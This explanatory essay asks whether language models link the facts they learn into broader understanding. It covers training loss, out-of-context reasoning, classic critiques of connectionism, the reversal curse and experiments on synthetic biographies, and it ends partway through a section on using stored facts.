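# Do Neural Networks Combine the Facts They Learn into General Understanding?

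## What does it mean for a network to learn a fact, and what more is being asked of it?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from immense amounts of text and can then state an enormous number of facts. Researchers have long disagreed about what else such a network gains. Critics hold that it learns only the individual items in its training material, without connecting separate facts, finding the pattern behind them, or learning what its data contain as a whole. Others expect that a network that has to fit so much text into one set of numbers will find what the pieces have in common.

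The dispute is about whether networks acquire meta-level understanding, which here means knowledge about a body of learned facts rather than the facts themselves. It includes knowing how the facts connect, what rule lies behind them, how reliable they are and what is missing. For example, someone who has memorised a list of capital cities shows this kind of understanding when they notice that the list contains no African countries.

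### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training works by adjusting these weights when the network makes mistakes. No one enters facts by hand. Whatever the model retains from training is stored in its weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

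The first stage is pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The network's weights start as random numbers. The network processes a stretch of text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to make the real text a little more probable. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples.

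The error is simple enough to compute by hand. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over all T tokens of a text is the loss:

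loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Pretraining has no goal other than making this number small, but predicting text written later takes more than storing the training text. Greene used the predictions of Qwen3, a family of open models released about a year earlier, to compress news articles from 2026. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text. The ordinary compression program gzip needed about 3.0 bits for each byte of news, while the largest Qwen3 model Greene tried needed 0.6, not counting the model, which is far larger than the articles. So the weights hold something that helps predict new text. We can't tell from the error what that is, because grammar, stock phrases and common knowledge all reduce it.

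Prediction of this kind still underlies the strongest systems. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in use mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from the company's figures that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since early 2026. This means that the typical probability the newest model assigns to the correct next token was growing by about 2 per cent a year and is now growing by about 17 per cent a year. Whether general understanding is growing too has to be measured separately.

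After pretraining, developers continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and the later training as helping it access that knowledge. Experimenters also use fine-tuning to teach a model synthetic facts, which are invented and so cannot have appeared in its earlier training. When a model answers a question about natural facts, the real ones from its original training, it may not have needed to reason, because the question and its answer may have appeared together in some document.

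A trained model draws information from its weights and its context, which consists of the question, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run from the first layer to the last. Because the number of layers is fixed, the amount of computation in one pass is limited. A model can do more computation before answering by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the context, so later passes can build on it.

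The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a model that answers immediately with one that reasons in writing, using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The first model answered "sugar cube". The second tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Such a success is ambiguous evidence of general understanding, because it shows that the model can reason over facts once they are written out, but not whether its weights held those facts in any connected form.

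### What one invented fact teaches

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added many invented passages to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. One passage states that Mars underwent political reform under Zorgon's leadership. After the words "political reform under", the model might give "Zorgon" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9. The adjustment that follows might raise the probability to two in a thousand, for a loss of 6.2. The loss measures only how likely the name is after these words.

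The loss on this document does not depend on whether the model can now answer "Who reformed Mars?", whether the sentence's claim agrees with other documents about Mars, or whether the document deserves belief. The model might still learn some of this. It uses the same weights for every text, so a change that makes one sentence likelier also shifts the probability of others. And if relating facts to one another helps the model predict other documents, then doing so lowers the loss on those documents. The formula alone does not determine which of these side effects occur or how strong they are.

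After each appearance of a passage in training, Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of a phrase in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and in a new sentence that combined several sentences of the passage. All three probabilities jumped, the original wording's most and the combination's least, then fell as training moved on to other text. When a passage came back ten times in varied wording instead of as identical copies, the gap between original and paraphrase almost disappeared. Combinations were slowest to build up but also faded more slowly. The model had 7 billion weights and each combination drew on a single passage, so the experiment is weak evidence about linking separate documents. It is good evidence that a model can learn wording, paraphrase and combination to different degrees, and that it learns a little of each from one encounter.

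Whether a model has learned a fact is therefore seldom a yes-or-no question. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of how efficiently models acquire facts, doubts that there is a clear binary definition, and notes that a model may get a fact, or enough to guess it, from text about something else. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when models with 360 million weights learned invented facts, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. Larger models presumably need fewer, since Chang and colleagues found a bigger gain per exposure at 7 billion weights than at 1 billion.

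More exposures of the same kind may not help a network learn what a text only implies. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) considers a document that states "Plato taught Aristotle". Training on it teaches a model to answer "Who did Plato teach?" The document also implies the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", but if no training text calls for that answer, nothing directly pushes the weights to store the fact in a form that can be used to answer the second question. The paper's title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food in it, but later, when hungry, hurried to the right spot.

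To test for the same thing in networks, Lampinen and colleagues generated 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook in full, and others used one to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some pairs out of every encoding exercise, so those pairs appeared only in the listings. After training, the model could recite the listings. It could also encode messages with the held-out pairs when the listing was in its context. Without the listing, it scored close to zero on those messages, even though it had learned both the pairs and how to encode.

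The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports a similar, older finding. Including "A robin is a bird" in the pretraining data did not make models assign a higher probability to "Robins can fly", although trained models could draw that inference when the first sentence was in their context.

Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim to one kind of generalisation that training on text seems to supply poorly, and they stress that networks generalise well in many other ways. In one of their tests, where similar things tended to share attributes, association alone was enough for a model to reach many answers it had never seen. Their models were also small and trained from scratch on artificial data. This kept the experiments clean, but it is uncertain how far the results apply to a system trained on a large part of the internet.

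### Reasoning with and without the context

Researchers study the gap between what a model can infer from text in front of it and what it can infer from its weights. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not present in the context. Evans gives this example: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? A model reasons in context if it writes that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. If it has to answer immediately and still says "Camilo José Cela", it has reasoned out of context, presumably by combining the two facts within the forward pass.

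The word "presumably" is needed because, as Evans grants, one often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or recalled a stored answer. He picks the Swift question because few people are likely ever to have written it down with its answer.

When a model trains on many examples and can afterwards describe the rule behind them, Evans thinks part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. Other cases involve a model's behavior instead of its answers to questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, even though the prompt contained no instruction about language.

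Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary, which affects what counts as evidence. Evans's primer includes arithmetic without written steps, such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), where the question supplies everything needed. Evans's 2023 slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, use a stricter definition, in which the premises are in separate training documents and absent from the prompt, and the model may not write out steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, likewise keeps premises such as a < b and b < c in the training data and then tests a < c. The stricter definition is the useful one for studying how a model's learned facts relate to one another, because arithmetic in one pass shows only how much computation a pass can hold.

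Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, describe the ability as deducing implications by associating concepts. They argue that this mechanism produces both the good generalisations and the false inferences that appear when a model learns new facts by fine-tuning. If they are right, an experiment that counts only correct inferences will overrate a model that links concepts indiscriminately.

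### Six abilities

Meta-level understanding is too loose a phrase to test as it stands. It splits into six abilities, which the later sections take in this order:

1. Use a fact in a new form. After training on "Plato taught Aristotle", the model can say who taught Aristotle.
2. Combine two facts. It answers the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize with no written steps.
3. State the rule behind many examples. After training on number pairs such as 3 and 17, or 10 and 24, it says that the rule is to add 14.
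4. Know things about the data themselves, such as their reliability. It gives more weight to a new claim from a source that has usually been right than to one from a source that has usually been wrong.
5. Report what training has taught it. After fine-tuning on risky financial choices, in examples that never mention risk, it describes itself as "risk-loving".
6. Notice a connection unprompted. Asked only to summarise the passage about Zorgon, it remarks that another document in its training named a different leader.

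The first of these concerns a single fact, so strictly speaking it is not knowledge about a body of facts. It is on the list because a model that can only repeat a sentence in its original form has almost nothing it can relate to other facts.

A network can have some of these abilities and lack others. A model might call itself risk-loving because fine-tuning shifted one broad tendency, without combining any facts. It might infer a rule from a thousand examples that all point the same way and still miss a link between two facts that appeared only once each in training. Chain of thought can also change the result, because a model that fails the Swift question when it must answer at once may get it right if it can first write two sentences. The sixth ability, noticing a connection, needs a different kind of test. An experimenter can test the other five with a question or task that calls for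 the ability, but a question about a connection already points to it. A test of noticing therefore has to give the model some other task and check whether the connection comes up.

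## Who says networks learn only what they are taught, and how good are the arguments?

The complaint that networks learn separate items but miss the connections between them is older than language models. Philosophers and psychologists developed its main versions between 1978 and 1993, partly as claims about human minds that networks then failed to match. The versions disagree about what networks are missing, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

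### Thoughts that come in families

In the 1980s many psychologists took up neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked this approach in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and named this property systematicity. To show what its absence would look like, they imagined someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book. That person might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this problem, because they build both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thoughts must work the same way.

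The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind used one unit, or one group of units, for each thought. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" contains no smaller unit for John, so it has no inherent connection to the unit for "the girl loves John". Reasoning in such a network could have similar arbitrary gaps. For example, one can build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A designer could add the missing units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this only stipulates the result and does not explain what mechanism makes every mind systematic. The only such mechanism they knew of was classical computation, in which a program applies rules to symbols according to the symbols' structure.

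*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a language of thought (an inner code with parts and a grammar) out of network units offers no alternative to the classical theory. Several researchers designed networks in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. The second half of the dilemma, though important to psychologists, hardly matters here. If training produced a classical system inside a language model, the model could still connect its facts, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn would have won their argument about the mind.

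Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt vocabulary from systematicity, since a person can learn the word "cat" without knowing what to call a deciduous conifer. Particular facts look more like vocabulary than like grammar, so systematicity may not apply to them either. A mind that can think that Plato taught Aristotle can also think that Aristotle taught Plato, but it can't work out which is true from that ability alone. A model could therefore be perfectly systematic in handling sentences and still store its facts one by one.

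Their claim about inference comes closer. If a mind infers "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" from "Plato taught Aristotle" by using the structure of the thought, it should make the same inference about any other teacher and pupil. A model that makes the inference for some teacher-pupil pairs but not others would have the kind of gap they expected in networks.

### Information that stays in one place

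Stich (1978) observed in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that much of the information in people's heads never becomes available for general reasoning. English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, so they presumably store something like the rules of grammar, but most could not state those rules. Vision works similarly. Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of dots, with part of one copy shifted sideways. People saw that part in front of the rest or behind it and could not say why, although their visual systems must have measured the shift.

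Beliefs, by contrast, are what Stich calls "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that he is. But if your brain merely uses the rule to process English, you won't draw that conclusion, even though the information is in your head.

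One could run the same test on a language model by teaching it the rule, telling it that the rule's condition holds, and checking whether it draws the conclusion. But the example also weakens a careless form of the critique, because people have plenty of isolated information, and having it does not show that a mind is defective. Critics must therefore argue either that networks have only isolated information or that they isolate the kind of thing people would simply believe. The codebook experiment in *Latent learning* is an example of the second, because the model could recite pairs of symbols but could not use them to encode a message.

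The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that the visual system makes inferences all the way from the retina to a judgement of distance. Stich largely agrees, but denies that this makes the intermediate information a belief. A specialised system can make inferences from information that is useless for anything else. So when researchers find that a language model derives intermediate information while making a prediction, they still have to check whether it can use the same information in an unrelated task.

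### Knowledge "in the system" and knowledge "to the system"

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith drew a related distinction for networks. What a network learns, they wrote, is knowledge "in the system" but not yet knowledge "to the system", a line Dennett (1993) quotes in *Learning and Labeling*, his commentary on their article. A network stores everything it knows about a subject together in one set of connections. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith saw benefits in this, but the drawback is that nothing can then operate on one part of the knowledge separately from the rest.

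On their account, children get past this stage. Karmiloff-Smith (1986), *From meta-processes to conscious access*, opens with the remark that young children know something about language that a spider does not know about weaving webs. Her theory of representational redescription holds that children keep working on skills they have already mastered, recoding them in a form that they can inspect and rearrange. McClelland (2021), *Representational Redescription*, retells her example of a French-speaking child who at first uses "un mouchoir" correctly. Later the same child may say "un de mouchoir" to mean one handkerchief as opposed to just any handkerchief. This is bad French, but it suggests that the child has begun to separate two functions of "un". The error then goes away, and the child talks as before but uses a different kind of knowledge to do so.

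In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, children start to recode what they know once they have mastered it, whereas a network almost stops learning from material it already predicts well. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training adjustment pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Errors on other texts can still reshape what a language model has mastered, because it uses the same weights for all its material, but they may not make that knowledge easier to inspect.

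McClelland had reason to resist the criticism, because it targeted one of his own networks. That network learned from examples to judge which side of a balance would go down. Like children, it first used only the number of weights and later also their distance from the middle. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wrote that a network goes no further than this kind of learning, whereas a child builds on it. McClelland agrees that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He describes later work with Andrew Lampinen, who led the *Latent learning* paper. In that later work, a pattern of activity specified the connection weights of a second network. A further network learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and could then do this for games it had not practised converting. So a network can operate on a description of what another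 network knows. But Lampinen set it up to do so, whereas a child starts unprompted, and McClelland thinks networks still do not start on their own.

Dennett suggested that redescription depends on language. A polar bear has elaborate skills for dealing with snow but cannot consider snow in general. He speculated that children begin by repeating words like "Hot!" near the stove without much idea of what they mean, and that these words become labels, which a mind can store, compare and combine. If this is right, a network that learns from text is better placed than the ones Clark and Karmiloff-Smith criticised, because its training material is already full of labels. A model that writes out its reasoning also turns some of what it knows into text that it can use in later steps. The parallel is imperfect because writing these steps doesn't change the model's weights, whereas a child's labels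 stay in memory.

Others doubted that redescription has to create anything new. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, imagines a child, Paloma, who can draw a person only by running through a fixed routine. Later, when asked to draw a man that does not exist, she leaves out a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would infer that she has recoded the routine into separate parts. Abrahamsen thinks she may only have learned to use her old concept of a leg to find the right place in the old routine. Carassa and Tirassa similarly argue that the theory concerns how a system uses its knowledge rather than how it represents it. On this view, a language model does not need a second, tidier copy of its facts, and a researcher who looked for one and found none would have learned little about what the model can do.

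### Predicting something and being able to discuss it

Critics say that present-day models have no access to what their own predictions imply. Suppose a developer trains one network on text and on silent video, without pairing the two. The network might learn to predict that a glass pushed off a table in a video will fall and break, yet be unable to say anything sensible about the video. The critics argue that to discuss videos, it needs training data that pair video with text, such as clips with descriptions. On this view, predicting an event and talking about it are separate skills, and each needs its own examples.

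Some fine-tuned models correctly describe habits that nobody described to them, which is evidence against the view that networks learn only what they are taught. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may describe its code as insecure. A critic can answer that the model probably already had an internal feature for unsafe code, and the words for it, and that fine-tuning only left this feature permanently on. A learned bias in favour of Canadians would be a harder test, because a model is unlikely to already have a feature for that.

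This answer concedes that predicting and describing share some storage, if one internal feature both shapes the model's code and supplies the words for describing it. That leaves a narrower claim, that a model can report what it has learned only where earlier training had already connected the behaviour to its name. Researchers can check this by looking inside the network. Commercial video models can't settle the matter, because online video usually comes with speech, titles and captions, which are the kind of data that would connect what a model predicts to words.

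Another recent argument is that a network trained to imitate a learner can copy its performance at a given stage but not its improvement. Suppose a game-playing program starts out hopeless and improves over a million games by changing its own weights. A developer trains a second network, built like a language model, to predict the program's moves throughout this history, and then freezes the second network's weights. The frozen network may copy a beginner's play well, or an expert's. To copy the improvement, it would have to reproduce, in temporary activity alone, what the program achieved through a million rounds of changes to its weights. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would eventually find the learning program itself, but a real network can only settle on whichever setting of its own weights comes closest. If the same is true of language models, they can imitate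 a person before or after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning that took place during that month.

Proponents therefore predict that a model trained on data with no linear algebra could not build on the subject's textbooks if they were placed in its context. The model would have to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and they argue that a single pass has too few layers to work through the whole sequence. They say written notes would not help, because the model would process them with the same weights, which were never trained on linear algebra. Opponents reply that each written step makes the result of a full pass available to the first layer of the next, and that a model could learn to write explanations that its early layers can process quickly. Settling the dispute would require running the experiment.

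Whether or not it is correct, the argument allows for a good deal of connected knowledge. It assumes that a model can understand linear algebra after ordinary training on the subject, and casts doubt only on whether text in the context can replace that training. It is therefore a reason to distrust written reasoning when the model lacks a whole system of concepts, but a much weaker reason when the model only has to combine two familiar facts.

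### Why a network might store a common cause

The main argument on the other side is that a network has to predict an enormous amount of text with a fixed number of weights, so it does better to store a common cause once than to store each of its effects.

Take 1,000 towns in 50 countries, and five facts about each town that depend only on its country, such as its currency and its international dialling code. Storing every fact separately takes 5,000 entries. Storing the country of each town takes 1,000, and five facts about each country take another 250, which makes 1,250. The smaller scheme also generalises. Once the network learns that an unfamiliar town is in Poland, it has the currency and the dialling code for nothing. With n towns, c countries and k facts, the separate list needs n × k entries and the shared scheme needs n + c × k, so sharing takes less space when

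n > c × k / (k − 1)

For 50 countries and five facts, this means at least 63 towns. With fewer towns, the plain list is more compact, so the argument does not favour connection in every case, even if its premises are accepted.

The compression argument may supply the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. They wrote that association can only build an internal model of the redundancies in experience. A defender of networks can accept this and reply that, given enough experience and too little capacity to store it all, the best model of those redundancies will have structure. Names appear as both subject and object in millions of sentences, and a network that handled "John" separately in each position would waste a lot of capacity. Abrahamsen made the related point that the networks of her day generalised well because they stored the elements of a subject mixed together, which also made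 those elements hard to separate.

The argument has weak points. The training loss includes no penalty for storage, so a network with room for all 5,000 entries can keep them without increasing its loss. The shared scheme also requires more computation, since the network must look up the town's country and then the country's currency within one pass.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discussed skeletonisation, a technique that removes the least relevant units from a trained network. The trimmed network is perhaps easier to use for new purposes, but Abrahamsen notes that it fits the original training data less well. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith therefore suggested trimming a copy and keeping the original. This raises another doubt, because if the trimmed network is useful mainly for new tasks, reducing the training loss may do little to produce it.

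### When connecting facts lowers the training error

If a connection helps with a fraction f of all tokens and reduces the loss on those tokens by g on average, it reduces the overall loss by f × g. Both f and g can vary widely between connections.

Suppose the question about Taylor Swift's birth year and the Nobel Prize occurs with its answer once in a trillion tokens, and the answer is a single token. If combining the two facts raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss on that token falls by 6.2 and the average loss falls by about six trillionths. Now suppose that knowing a town's country reduces the loss on one token in 100,000 by 0.5. The average loss then falls by five millionths, roughly 800,000 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why a network's success with one sort of connection is little evidence of how it will do with another.

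Even if a question comes up often, a network can memorise the answer if the wording is always the same, and this reduces its loss just as far as combining the facts would. Learning the connection between the facts has an advantage only when its consequences are so varied that memorising each one would take more capacity or more training. If documents usually restate the premises beside the conclusion, the network can learn to read the premises from the context without ever linking them in its weights.

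Some of the abilities at issue may do almost nothing to lower the training loss. If one document credits Zorgon with the reform of Mars and another credits a rival, noticing the conflict lowers the loss only where some other text depends on it. Knowing which source is more reliable is somewhat more useful, because it helps predict later documents if they tend to agree with that source. Training seems least likely to teach a network to point out a link between two documents unprompted, because people seldom write such remarks in a form that would train the habit.

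All this suggests that networks will connect facts where many different passages require the same connection without stating the premises, where separate storage would strain their capacity, and where the computation fits into one pass. Elsewhere they will tend to leave facts unconnected. Critics and defenders could both partly accept this prediction. It allows for the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, but implies that the gaps should depend on the training data rather than occur anywhere.

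The codebook experiment counts against an optimistic version of the prediction, that practice with some facts is enough to connect others of the same kind. Many of the pairs appeared both in a listing and in encoding exercises, so a single store for both purposes would have saved space. Yet the model still could not encode from memory using the pairs it had seen only in listings. Perhaps it had enough room to keep two stores, in which case more data or a smaller network should force it to merge them. Or perhaps the model has to see each fact in the new use, in which case practice on other facts will never be enough. The experiment as described does not show which explanation is right.

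The prediction would be refuted in the critics' favour if a network trained on thousands of varied documents that required combining certain facts still failed on consequences it had not seen, provided the network was too small to memorise the consequences and the combination was simple enough for one pass. It would be refuted in the opposite direction if a network reliably connected facts when no training text required that kind of connection, because something besides the training error would have to explain the result. To make the prediction testable, an experimenter should hold constant how often each fact appears in training and vary only the number of documents that require the link. Success on new consequences should rise with that number, and if it stays flat the account is wrong.

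## Can a network use a fact in a form it was never shown?

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact stated in reverse. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model trained on a fact in one direction does not automatically learn it in the other.

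### A fact taught in one direction

The researchers invented celebrities and gave each a unique description, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of the celebrities, every training sentence gave the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first. A last group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements hold in either order. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on all three groups and then asked it about the first two in new wordings.

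| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model might learn something about a reversed fact and still give the wrong answer. To test for this, Berglund and colleagues gave models a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the data. They detected no difference at any model size from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Neither a larger dataset nor a question-and-answer format helped.

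The researchers found a similar gap in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such later training had the same gap.

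### What the weight update changes

The reason lies in the training loss. For a sentence of the form "A is B", the loss is a sum of three terms (treating each part as one token):

loss = −ln p(A) − ln p(is | A) − ln p(B | A is)

Each term depends only on words further to the left. Training on the last term adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A. Answering the reversed question depends on p(A | B is), which is not in the sum, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out. The model is trained to predict A, but only from the text before the sentence, so it learns at most that this name is slightly more likely to open a document.

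Probability theory doesn't require a language model that has learned "A is B" to also complete "B is" with A, even though both sentences state the same fact. The model assigns probabilities to texts, and the two sentences are different texts. It can give B a high probability after "A is" and A a low probability after "B is" without any inconsistency.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the network's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would be sensible to change the representation of B to carry information about A as well, but the update is "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A now, not on having to predict A from B later.

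Because the network uses the same weights for everything, a model that had seen many facts in both orders might have learned to store every new fact in a way that works in both. Thirty celebrities described in both orders may have been too few to teach that. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. The model scored close to zero on the remaining 200 reversals.

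Practice with 99 per cent of the facts therefore did not carry over to the rest. As with the codebooks, the model may have had room to store each direction separately.

*GLM* is a family of models that learn partly by filling in blanks, using the text on both sides of the gap. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama, trained from left to right, scored zero. The reversal curse therefore comes from left-to-right prediction and does not affect every neural network.

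### The same fact in the context

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, saw this as confirming an argument from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, that networks without explicit variables cannot extend a universal relationship beyond the range of their examples. He traces the argument to Fodor and Pylyshyn's paired sentences about who loves whom. He calls language models "pointillistic masses of blurry memory", meaning that their answers depend on the precise wording of the question and on what their training data happened to contain.

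The usual reply is that the same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the context. If the prompt includes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", GPT-4 can say who her son is. The model can therefore represent the fact in both directions and infer one from the other, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted networks would have. It fails when it has to retrieve the fact from its weights, which looks more like Stich's isolated information than like a lack of grammatical structure in thought.

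Marcus is unimpressed by this reply. He thinks a model has an abstraction only superficially if it can apply it in one setting but not in another, and that nobody should have to supply a fact to get its consequence. He has a point if the question is whether a model understands the facts it has learned, because those facts are in the weights. His diagnosis that networks lack any way to handle variables is less convincing. A network uses the same weights in both settings, so one with that defect should fail in both.

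*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two settings by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents, either as fine-tuning data or all at once in its context, and then asking the same questions. With the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse* in its context, the model got nearly every reversal right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although the test offered only four names and guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model always chose a name it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

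The gap was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In another test, a model had to draw every available conclusion about a category from only the larger category it belonged to. The context gave hardly any advantage there because both methods did badly.

Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception that favours fine-tuning. They built an artificial world of 110 categories by replacing the words for real animals and objects, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about this world, the model did better than chance on reversed facts. The other facts in the articles may have helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also connect eagles to birds through wings, even if it was never told that eagles are birds. Association is enough to produce this modest kind of connection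 between facts.

The advantage of learning from context also has limits. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models a long sequence of ordinary words generated by a random walk over a hidden grid, so each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models' internal activity came to mirror the grid. But when they were given examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked to apply it to a new word, their accuracy reached only about 40 per cent, even on the easier, smaller grid. Some of the models passed 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Leading commercial models that reason in writing had partial success. So the reply to Marcus holds for facts stated outright in the context, but much less for structure a model has to infer from it.

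### Stored, but under the wrong key

A model can also fail on questions that run in the same direction as its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, home town, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

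When each person had one biography, and every biography gave the six facts in the same order, the model learned to recite them almost perfectly. It then correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes over the data did not help. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Varying the order helped more than varying the wording. Five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70 per cent, while five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41 per cent.

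To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify a piece of information from a network's internal activity. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe could hardly ever identify Anya Briar Forger's employer just after the model had processed her name, or even several sentences later. The probe's accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent only at the word just before the employer's name.

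When the biography reaches her employer, the context already holds her name, birth date, home town, university and subject, and any combination of these picks her out. The loss rewards predicting the right employer, whichever clues the network used. The network may have stored something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only her name then lacks the clues the network needs to find the employer. Shuffling the sentences makes the other clues unreliable, because any of them may come after the employer, whereas the name always comes first. In models trained on the shuffled and reworded biographies, probes could read off all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

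Two further results show that extra training on some people can teach a network to store facts about others under their names. When only some people had several varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had just one. And when the model saw questions about half the people mixed in with everyone's biographies during its original training, it answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment found no comparable transfer for reversals, although it gave the network far more practice.

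The difference may be that a forward question only requires the network to learn to use the name as the key for retrieving the employer. The biography already trains it to produce the employer when the name appears earlier in the text. A reversed question needs the name as the output, and no amount of training on other people teaches the network to produce this particular name from this particular employer, university and birth date.

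### Doing something with a stored fact

A model that can state a fact on request may be unable to use it for anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, also from 2023. They took models that could give almost everyone's birth date and university subject and fine-tuned them on tasks that required one more operation. One task was to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Another was to say which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject, based on invented scores for 100 subjects.

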